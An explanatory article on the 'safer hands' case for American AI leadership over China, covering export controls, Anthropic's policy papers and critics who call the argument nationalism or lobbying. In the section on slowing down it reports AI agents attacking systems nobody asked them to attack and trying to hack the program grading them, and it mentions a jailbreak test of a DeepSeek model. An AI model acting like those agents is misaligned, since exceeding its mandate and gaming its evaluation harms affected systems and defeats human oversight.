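# The "safer hands" argument for Western AI leadership: critiques of it as nationalism or commercial self-interest

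## What the safer-hands argument says and which policies it supports

The safer-hands argument is that advanced artificial intelligence is less dangerous if Western, mainly American, developers build it first and keep the lead. The rival in question is nearly always China, the only other country with AI laboratories close to the front of the field. Executives of American AI companies, US cabinet members and security analysts make the argument, and it is the reasoning behind the limits on chip sales to China that the US introduced in October 2022. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, those limits came after a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. Critics have called the argument national chauvinism, a way for companies to escape regulation, and a way for established firms to shape security policy for their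 own profit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on large numbers of advanced chips, whose computing power is called compute. American companies design the best of these chips, so Washington can restrict access to them through export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and change it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student gains similar abilities. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that the practice is fairly common in the industry. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models on an industrial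 scale, against the model owners' rules.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will soon shift the balance of power between states.
2. The country that leads in AI will set the rules for its use.
3. Democratic governments answer to their citizens, and authoritarian governments do not.
4. Western developers take more safety precautions than Chinese ones.
5. A lead buys time for caution.

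Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the fullest recent statement of the argument in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, Chinese firms sell cheap systems across the world, and the Chinese state uses near-frontier AI for repression and hacking. Anthropic thinks that decisions in Washington during 2026 will determine which one happens.

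Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since illustrated such an advantage with rough numbers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that a country with AI equivalent to 100 million geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and 10 million to weapons research, and still have most of them left. A country three years behind, he writes, might be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

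In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had patched the vulnerabilities. This seems a strong argument about cyberattacks, but it applies less to drones and armies, which need factories as well as software.

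The paper only sketches how a lead in AI turns into rule-making. In the good scenario, a commanding advantage makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, so the coalition that sets global norms for AI grows, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance. In the bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres running second-tier models spread through poorer countries, and their price and presence give Beijing influence over those markets. Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability through the economic transition) and grants that a country with somewhat weaker models could come out ahead by spreading them faster. It also dislikes the word "race" because, it argues, there is no finish line.

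The premise about democracies rests on what the Chinese state already does. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Its main example is Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. It also cites censorship, hacking, and the sale of surveillance tools to other autocrats. These examples are hard to dismiss as evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party would like to use AI. But the surveillance tools in Xinjiang are not frontier models, and the claim that frontier models would make surveillance far cheaper and more pervasive is a forecast. The paper offers no matching evidence that democracies will restrain themselves. Amodei is less sure that they will than his company is in its paper. In his June essay he warns that an automated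 drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would object to, and that US agencies can buy Americans' personal data in bulk. He asks for new laws against both dangers. His version of the premise therefore applies only to democracies that add safeguards they do not yet have.

Anthropic cites figures to support the premise about precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get around a model's refusals). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Many Chinese laboratories also release open-weight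 models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be due to chance. But it measures only how readily a particular DeepSeek model helped a user who meant harm, under one technique, and not whether a developer can keep control of its own systems. The count of 3 in 13 covers only what laboratories publish, so a company that tests its models but doesn't publish the results looks the same as one that never tests.

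The last premise is that a lead gives time for safety. When two rivals are closely matched, Anthropic argues, companies feel pressure to release models before they have taken prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner had similarly argued that every month of lead would matter for safety. Without this premise, the argument would be about national power, with safety as an afterthought. But the premise holds only if the leader at some point uses the lead to slow down.

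### The call for a slowdown

For years Amodei saw little use in slowing AI development, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He publicly changed his mind on 12 September 2026, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents somewhat weaken the premise that Western laboratories are more careful than their rivals.

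His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In the essay's section on China, Amodei argued that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, a phrase that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and would either risk losing control of their systems or, having avoided that, be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington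 not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*.

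Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) presented the curbs on a rival as part of a wider case for slowing down worldwide. In this argument, the two fit together because a lead gives American companies time to be cautious, and export controls preserve or extend that lead. Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In its May paper, Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of about that length by 2028.

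The present lead is much shorter. In May, Anthropic estimated it at "at least several months", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar estimate. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to ChinaTechNews, ranked above most of the models Anthropic and OpenAI offered. Amodei's rule would therefore allow a slowdown of some months for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even the hoped-for lead would be much too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower work. On that view, no feasible lead would provide enough time, and an agreement with China is probably unavoidable.

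A key disagreement is whether the controls make such an agreement harder. Shultz objects that Amodei is inflaming relations with the country whose help the United States most needs on catastrophic risk. Leicht and Singer, who write for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise attribute Beijing's refusal partly to its fierce opposition to containment, though Singer expects that its position may change as Chinese companies see more signs of danger in their own models. Anthropic holds instead that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while still asking Washington to maintain export controls. This is a little evidence that talks and controls can coexist, though a hotline is a much smaller step than a joint slowdown.

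### Containment, diffusion and deregulation

People who accept all or most of the premises still disagree about what to do. One option is containment, which means denying China advanced chips and models. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls its version an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, gain a clear lead, deny adversaries the key components, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they back the coalition. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei adds that members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and renounce AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

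The case for containment depends on chips being both decisive and controllable. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The May paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Supporters outside the AI companies include Feith (2026), who told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are still close despite this disadvantage because of evasion through smuggling, rented access to data centres in Southeast Asia, and distillation. Its first two requests to policymakers are therefore to close the loopholes in the controls and to punish distillation.

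Diffusion means spreading American technology as widely as possible. It depends on the premise about rules, because American norms are expected to spread with American chips and models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan includes exporting what it calls the American AI technology stack, and Anthropic's third request in the May paper is to keep promoting such exports. A month later Amodei was less enthusiastic. He described the urge to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" as a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications, and compared AI to nuclear weapons instead.

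The two strategies conflict only when the customer is China. Some observers worry that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, which a diffusionist would see as a reason to keep selling. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind.

Supporters of deregulation appeal to the same fears. In June, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the view of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who by September was saying that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter". President Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to slow AI or limit the building of data centres, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House cited China in arguing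 against state regulation. In his September essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Within days, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used that danger to argue against Amodei's own proposal.

Whether the premises favour deregulation depends on how much safety rules would reduce the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate is rough, and a deliberate slowdown would reduce the lead much more. But if it is roughly right for ordinary rules, such as testing before release, someone who accepts the premises can support those rules without giving up the lead. Amodei asks for this combination, with tighter export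 controls, mandatory testing of frontier models patterned on aviation safety, and a government power to block releases. Deregulation relies on the premise about power but leaves the one about time unused, because a government that treats every delay as a gain for China will never use its lead to take precautions.

### Three objections that critics run together

In September 2026, a headline in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), also called the curbs "hostile" and "groundless". Different evidence bears on each of these three complaints.

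One criticism is that the argument is false. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of: on which capabilities, by how much, for how long, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Bauschard also argues that Amodei's essay is contradictory because it warns that AI may escape human control but treats AI as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven assumptions of Anthropic's May paper, beginning with the idea that the next two years will decide everything. These objections concern chips, models and the behaviour of states, so whether they are correct doesn't depend on Anthropic's nationality or commercial interests.

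A second complaint is that the framing is chauvinist because it treats danger as a property of nations. The framing could be chauvinist even if every premise of the argument were true, for instance if a speaker condemned China for conduct they excuse at home. Amodei told CBS News that "even the Chinese" do not want bioterrorism, and Shultz questions the word "even". Shultz's larger point is that the United States is the country now relying on AI in war, against Iran, with Anthropic as a willing supplier. Anthropic's defence is that it objects to the Communist Party and to any powerful authoritarian system, not to the Chinese people. The test of that defence is whether those who make it apply the same standard to both governments.

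Critics also say that the people making the argument are self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still objects because Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf adds in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Shultz makes a related charge about distillation, saying that Amodei has presented a commercial worry as a threat to national security.

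An interest of this kind does not change whether the premises are true, but it affects how far a reader should rely on the speaker's word, and some of the evidence depends on that word more than the rest. Feith's comparison of chips draws on public data and company roadmaps, which anyone can check. Anthropic claims that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* repeats this claim, but it concerns activity on Anthropic's own service, so outsiders have much less information with which to check it.

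## Critics who see national chauvinism

Some AI ethics scholars and other Western writers object less to the safer-hands argument's predictions than to the way its proponents sort developers by country and treat the result as a moral ranking. The strongest version of this complaint is that proponents use "democratic" to mean "made by an American company", conflate the Chinese government with the Chinese people, and trust or distrust developers based on where they are headquartered instead of how they behave.

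Anthropic's May paper uses the kind of language these critics dislike when it credits "democracies" with a large lead in compute. The chips come from Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other companies, and apart from export controls, voters have little say in what those companies do with their position. In a 2025 newsletter essay, *Why Do We Need AGI?*, Costigan argues that if technology companies also fend off regulation, the AI that America supposedly controls will really belong to one or two billionaires. This seems right about people who combine the safer-hands argument with calls for deregulation. It has less force against Anthropic, which says that elected governments should be responsible for AI, and whose chief executive wants Washington to be able to block releases.

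Costigan also describes an advertisement by American Edge, a campaign group backed by Meta. The screen turns red and a voice says that China has a darker vision of AI, while the advertisement shows the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing. Costigan calls the image highly misplaced. The photograph shows a Chinese citizen defying the Chinese army, but the advertisement groups them together as "China."

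A model's nationality is also a poor guide to how it behaves once other people have modified it. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, gives the example of Perplexity, an American start-up that lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Perplexity also used to offer a version of a DeepSeek model that had been further trained to remove the censorship. Ding concludes that an all-American or all-Chinese AI system is a fanciful idea. His example depends on these models being open-weight, so it is much weaker evidence about models that a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself.

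### From a forecast about governments to a charge against companies

The phrase "AI nationalism" began as a prediction in *AI Nationalism*, a 2018 essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. He argued that machine learning would unsettle economies and armies so much that governments would have to fund research, support "national champions", block foreign takeovers and perhaps nationalise companies. His most developed example was China, with its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, its state fund for the chip industry and its talk of taking 1% stakes in technology companies. But much of the essay is about Britain, which had let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind for £400 million in 2014.

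Hogarth called the nationalism he predicted a dangerous path and hoped that AI would become a global public good, under an organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations. For now, though, he favoured an "AI patriotism" for smaller countries. The distinction between patriotism and nationalism comes from George Orwell, who saw patriotism as devotion to a way of life that one does not want to force on others, and nationalism as the pursuit of power for one's own side.

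Hogarth mostly describes companies as things that governments fight over, but he did notice that companies could make use of this. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which described US technology companies as a key asset for America and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. Hogarth predicted that fear of China would stop the US government from bringing antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, but it later sued both.

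*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had earlier examined the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. It warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. It also looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. This objection doesn't depend on chauvinism, because even a fair-minded and accurate account of Chinese ambitions could do harm if it led both governments to prepare for the worst. Anthropic shares the worry about close competition but concludes that the United States should get further ahead.

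Later critics applied Hogarth's phrase, "AI nationalism", to American institutions. One account published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, treats the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as the model case. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Americans that they had to win an AI competition with China. AI Now Institute writers also describe policies that treat AI companies as strategic national assets and not merely as businesses. The institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy in several countries, uses the term for both what governments do and the stories they tell to justify it. It calls for scrutiny of any claim that spending on industrial policy serves the public.

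In 2026 the magazine Current Affairs made this charge against Amodei personally. Its essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* responds to his 19,000-word warning about AI, in which he worried about the Chinese Communist Party gaining the most advanced systems. The essay argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that Americans should judge which governments threaten them by which are aggressive beyond their borders. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese AI repression. The essay also accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, another takes this for aggression and arms in turn, and both end up less safe.

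The distinction between autocratic and aggressive is useful because people who make the safer-hands argument often move from one to the other without comment. Anthropic does have some evidence about conduct abroad. It cites Chinese state hacking and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Most large armies want such vehicles, so the hacking is better evidence of aggression.

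Current Affairs is less convincing when it argues that Amodei is nationalistic because he fails to see China as a country of human beings with the same desires and fears as Americans. Amodei fears China's government, and a government can be dangerous however ordinary its citizens are. The critic confuses the two by extending sympathy for the people to the regime.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

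Researchers can study how far American lawmakers talk this way. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, the future of journalism, election deepfakes, and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

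Leach first listed the witnesses by the interest they represented, then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into broad themes, and keeping memos on which shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings. Three stood out: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Leach called the third "AI nationalism" and acknowledges that this is broader than Hogarth's use of the phrase, because it covers rhetoric about national values as well as rivalry between states.

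Several of Leach's examples fit this argument well. Senator Chris Coons said that China insists on AI that reinforces the core values of the Communist Party, and wondered how to promote AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, contrasted China's "state-driven" approach to regulation with America's "market-driven" one and warned the senators against the state-driven approach. William Dally of Nvidia wanted to balance concerns about security and abuse against preserving the US lead. Leach concludes that tying AI to American ideals in this way shuts out criticism, because an objection to the technology starts to look like an objection to the country.

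Other examples fit badly. Leach includes a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies and researchers. Altman mentioned no country, and the connection to nationalism depends on Leach reading the remark as an appeal to the American dream. Coons was describing a Chinese government policy. Whether or not he was right about it, he did not confuse the government with the Chinese people.

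Leach also argues that industry witnesses set out these ideas and senators then took them up. The quotations don't establish that order, since Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified. Leach gives representative examples without counting how often each theme occurred, so a reader can't tell whether AI nationalism took up hours of testimony or a few minutes. Even the number of industry witnesses is uncertain, because the text gives it as ten of sixteen participants, while the appendix lists all 21 and places eight of them solely in the technology industry. The study does establish that senators and executives both spoke on the record of American AI companies as carriers of American values, in contrast to China.

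### Techno-orientalism

A harsher version of the charge is that fear of Chinese AI draws on techno-orientalism, an old stereotype of Asia as technically advanced but lacking in individuality or morals. The media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins set out the idea in their 1995 book *Spaces of Identity*, in a chapter on Western panic about Japan. Orientalism, as Edward Said had described it, let Europeans think of themselves as modern and of the East as backward. Morley and Robins argued that when Japanese success in electronics made that picture hard to sustain, a new one replaced it, in which the Japanese were modern but cold and machine-like. In 2015 David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu extended the analysis to China in the collection *Techno-Orientalism*. They observed that Western stories tend to portray the Japanese as inventors of machines and the Chinese as a mass of machine-like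 labour.

In an argument about AI, the stereotype would appear as a claim that Chinese culture makes people obedient or careless about right and wrong. Richard Moore, a US Air Force general, came close to this in July 2023 while discussing military AI at the Hudson Institute in Washington. He described American society as Judeo-Christian and said that it had a moral compass and that not everybody has one. He was inferring virtue from ancestry, without referring to anything an army had done.

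The main premises of the safer-hands argument concern courts, elections, censorship and police powers, which anyone can check and a country can change. Anthropic's May paper also counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the democracies whose companies built the lead in chips, and someone who distrusted Chinese culture as such would be unlikely to rely on Taiwan.

A milder version of the stereotype, though, is the belief that China can act as one disciplined body. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. ChinAI disputes this with evidence on how technology spreads there. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and personnel between its military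 and civilian industries. It would be unfair to call Amodei's claim "orientalist", since he was describing a state, but the claim does seem to overrate how well that state coordinates its companies.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Most of these complaints apply to one Anthropic policy. The company already refused to serve customers in certain places, including China and, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), Russia, North Korea and Iran. Some companies from these places got round the restriction through subsidiaries abroad, until Anthropic closed that route on 4 September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any business whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in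 such a region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that no US AI company had set such a limit before, and that it would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

The main reason Anthropic gives is legal. Companies under the control of an authoritarian state may have to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and they find it hard to refuse, whatever their employees would prefer. A subsidiary in another country might therefore serve the Chinese army or security agencies.

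Yao Shunyu, a Chinese-born physicist who had worked on Claude for almost a year, resigned 15 days after the announcement and soon joined Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributes about 40% of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements, especially the recent description of China as an "adversarial nation". Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the phrase. The rest of the decision involved internal matters that Yao could not discuss.

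This is one researcher's account, and the percentages are an estimate of Yao's own motives. It is still informative because Yao had worked inside the company. Yao also had little reason to exaggerate, since the same post recommends Anthropic as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI. In the post, Yao objects to how Anthropic talked about China but does not discuss the 50% threshold or dispute that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate.

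The rule follows legal exposure rather than national origin to the extent that it tests who owns a company, not the ancestry or citizenship of the people in it. A California start-up whose founder was born in Shanghai passes the ownership test. A Singapore company with American managers and a majority owner in Beijing fails it, and that owner is within reach of Chinese law.

The announcement's threshold only roughly matches the legal duties it is meant to address. The announcement doesn't say how a subsidiary could show that its parent can't reach its data, and the duties are less clear than it suggests. In ChinAI, Ding grants that China's regulations on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige an AI laboratory to share certain discoveries with the state first, but he cites a study that found the regulations vague about who must report and how serious a flaw has to be. A company can't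 settle such questions for every customer, so a simple threshold is defensible, though it will shut out some harmless businesses.

Enforcement is even less precise. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes Anthropic checking, among other signs, the time zone on a user's computer. A time zone suggests where the user is but doesn't show who owns the user's employer.

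In the announcement, Anthropic also gives a reason unrelated to legal compulsion, which is that Chinese-controlled firms could use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries". This wording ties trust to where a company is headquartered, which is what the critics object to. Most likely, the ownership test itself has a sound basis in legal exposure, while parts of the justification, including the phrase Yao objected to, are about nations.

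### Holding both governments to one standard

Anthropic's defence, that it objects to the Communist Party and not to the Chinese people, became more careful over time. The announcement of the ownership rule did not explain the focus on the Party or express respect for the Chinese people. By May 2026, Anthropic said it focused on the Party as the regime most able to entrench authoritarian rule with AI, and it expressed deep respect for the Chinese people and China's AI researchers. The people under surveillance in Xinjiang are Chinese citizens, so a complaint on their behalf is hard to see as hostility to China's population.

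In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026), who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, agrees with the defenders that Amodei's motives are sincere. Zhang thinks Amodei really believes that liberal democracy is the better system and that AI will greatly increase national power, though many Chinese technologists now see only anti-Chinese ideology. When Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance, the acquaintance found it almost too simple to be the whole story.

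People who make the argument sincerely can still hold a double standard without noticing it. To test for one, a reader can describe the conduct without naming the country, look for a Western government that behaves the same way, and compare the judgements and proposed remedies for the two governments.

Amodei is fairly even-handed on surveillance, since he also objects to US agencies buying Americans' data in bulk. But he proposes different remedies, asking for legislation at home and a chip embargo against China. That can be consistent if American courts and voters can correct their government and Chinese ones cannot. Trust in American leadership then depends on those institutions working, so a defender should be able to say what sort of failure would end that trust, because someone who can't imagine any is trusting the country rather than its institutions.

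Legal compulsion is a harder case for Anthropic because American law can also force companies to hand over data to intelligence agencies. A business in Brazil or France could therefore use the reasoning behind the ownership rule to refuse American AI, including Claude. Anthropic could answer that an American company can fight such an order in an independent court. That is a real difference, but it would not reassure a foreign customer much if the court's main concern was the rights of Americans.

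Appeals to national security are the hardest to defend against the charge of chauvinism. Chhabra told the Senate, on Anthropic's behalf, that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. Such loyalty need not be chauvinist if the speaker accepts the same loyalty from people in other countries. But if every company should put its own country's security first, then a Chinese laboratory that helps the Chinese army is doing what Chhabra asks of American companies. Anyone who condemns the laboratory needs a different reason, such as what the army does with the help, and that reason would apply equally to an American company whose government did the same.

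## Critics who see a lobbying tool against regulation

American companies and their allies have cited the Chinese threat in disputes over facial recognition, mergers, privacy, copyright and the testing of AI models. Many of these disputes began as domestic ones. Critics conclude that the safer-hands argument is often used in Washington to defeat regulation, whether or not its forecast is accurate.

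These critics describe a recurring pattern in which a legislature proposes a rule for a domestic problem, such as companies scanning faces without permission, and the companies reply that the rule would slow American developers. The companies then count any American loss as a gain for China, which turns a question about privacy into one about national security. Supporters of the rule now have to show that it won't weaken the country, which is harder than showing that it protects users. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that choices with several legitimate answers come to look like matters of national survival, and leniency like the only patriotic option.

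This argument leaves out how much the rule would slow American developers and how much a Chinese developer would gain from the delay. A rule can raise a company's expenses without slowing its work, and it can delay a product without helping a Chinese laboratory catch up. A lobbyist who gives neither figure might still be right, but has assumed the point in dispute.

Samm Sacks, a China scholar at the think tank New America, told the AI policy publication Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" (*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The results since 2018 have been more mixed than her remark suggests.

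### Facebook and the antitrust bills

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as a real strategic threat. He said that if American law restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors that operated under different rules. His notes for the hearing, which Hogarth quoted in 2018, contained the same argument against breaking up Facebook.

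Two years earlier, according to Transformer, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt to win over the Chinese government. Many Americans changed their minds about China in those years, so the change alone doesn't show bad faith. But Zuckerberg voiced his new view just when Facebook needed a defence against regulation.

In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the size of American technology companies should also consider the Chinese ones, which she said nobody was going to break up. The AI Now Institute points out that the Chinese government soon acted against its own large technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Some scholars think the state was reasserting control over private business more than protecting competition. Either way, Chinese companies were less free from government intervention than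 Sandberg's comparison suggested.

The national security version of the argument became more detailed in 2021, when Congress was considering several antitrust bills. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper on the national security risks it saw in the bills. One bill would have made large platforms share data and work with other services, which CCIA said might include foreign ones. Others would have limited acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials then sent a letter making similar arguments, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the bills became law.

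The signatories' ties are a reason to check their claims, some of which are fairly sound. A merger rule that binds Amazon but not Alibaba would be lopsided, but this is a weak reason to have no rule, because Congress could extend it to foreign firms operating in the United States. In an executive order that July, the Biden administration rejected the general argument and called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. Economists dispute whether one giant or several smaller firms would innovate faster, and pointing to China does not settle the question.

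In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about privacy, warning that a proposed federal law could make American companies less competitive in the race with China. AI Now objects that such warnings treat China as a place without data rules, when it had a growing body of data protection law and the United States had no comparable federal law. The analysts AI Now cites claim only that Chinese companies can't do whatever they like with personal data, not that China enforces those laws well.

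### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

AI companies asked for regulation at first. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that it was essential, but according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Other investors and executives opposed regulation more consistently. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance.

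California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft reports that opponents also made economic arguments about innovation, and that the security argument is more effective in national politics. The second claim is plausible because state legislators are not responsible for the country's defence.

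Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's opponents got the veto they wanted, but that is weak evidence that talk of China led to it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers disclose their safety policies and protects whistleblowers. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which prompted new calls for deregulation in Washington. California's decision probably depended more on the lighter requirements than on fear of China, which should have made the second bill harder to pass than the first.

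### OpenAI's submission and the moratorium on state laws

In March 2025 AI companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's account, brings it up in every policy proposal. The company wanted data centres built faster, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Copyright is perhaps the clearest example of a domestic dispute turned into a security question, because the people with the most to lose are American writers and artists.

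OpenAI also warned that state rules could impose burdensome compliance requirements and so undermine national security. It complained of a "patchwork" of proposed laws and suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked more directly for preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on frontier models. Abiri sees these requests as part of a pattern in which companies offer voluntary cooperation and ask for relief from binding rules.

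Abiri includes Anthropic in the pattern, quoting a submission in which it supported strengthening American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. But in the same submission, Anthropic asked federal agencies to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would give the government more power over Anthropic. Grouping companies by how they talk about China therefore misses a difference in the policies they want.

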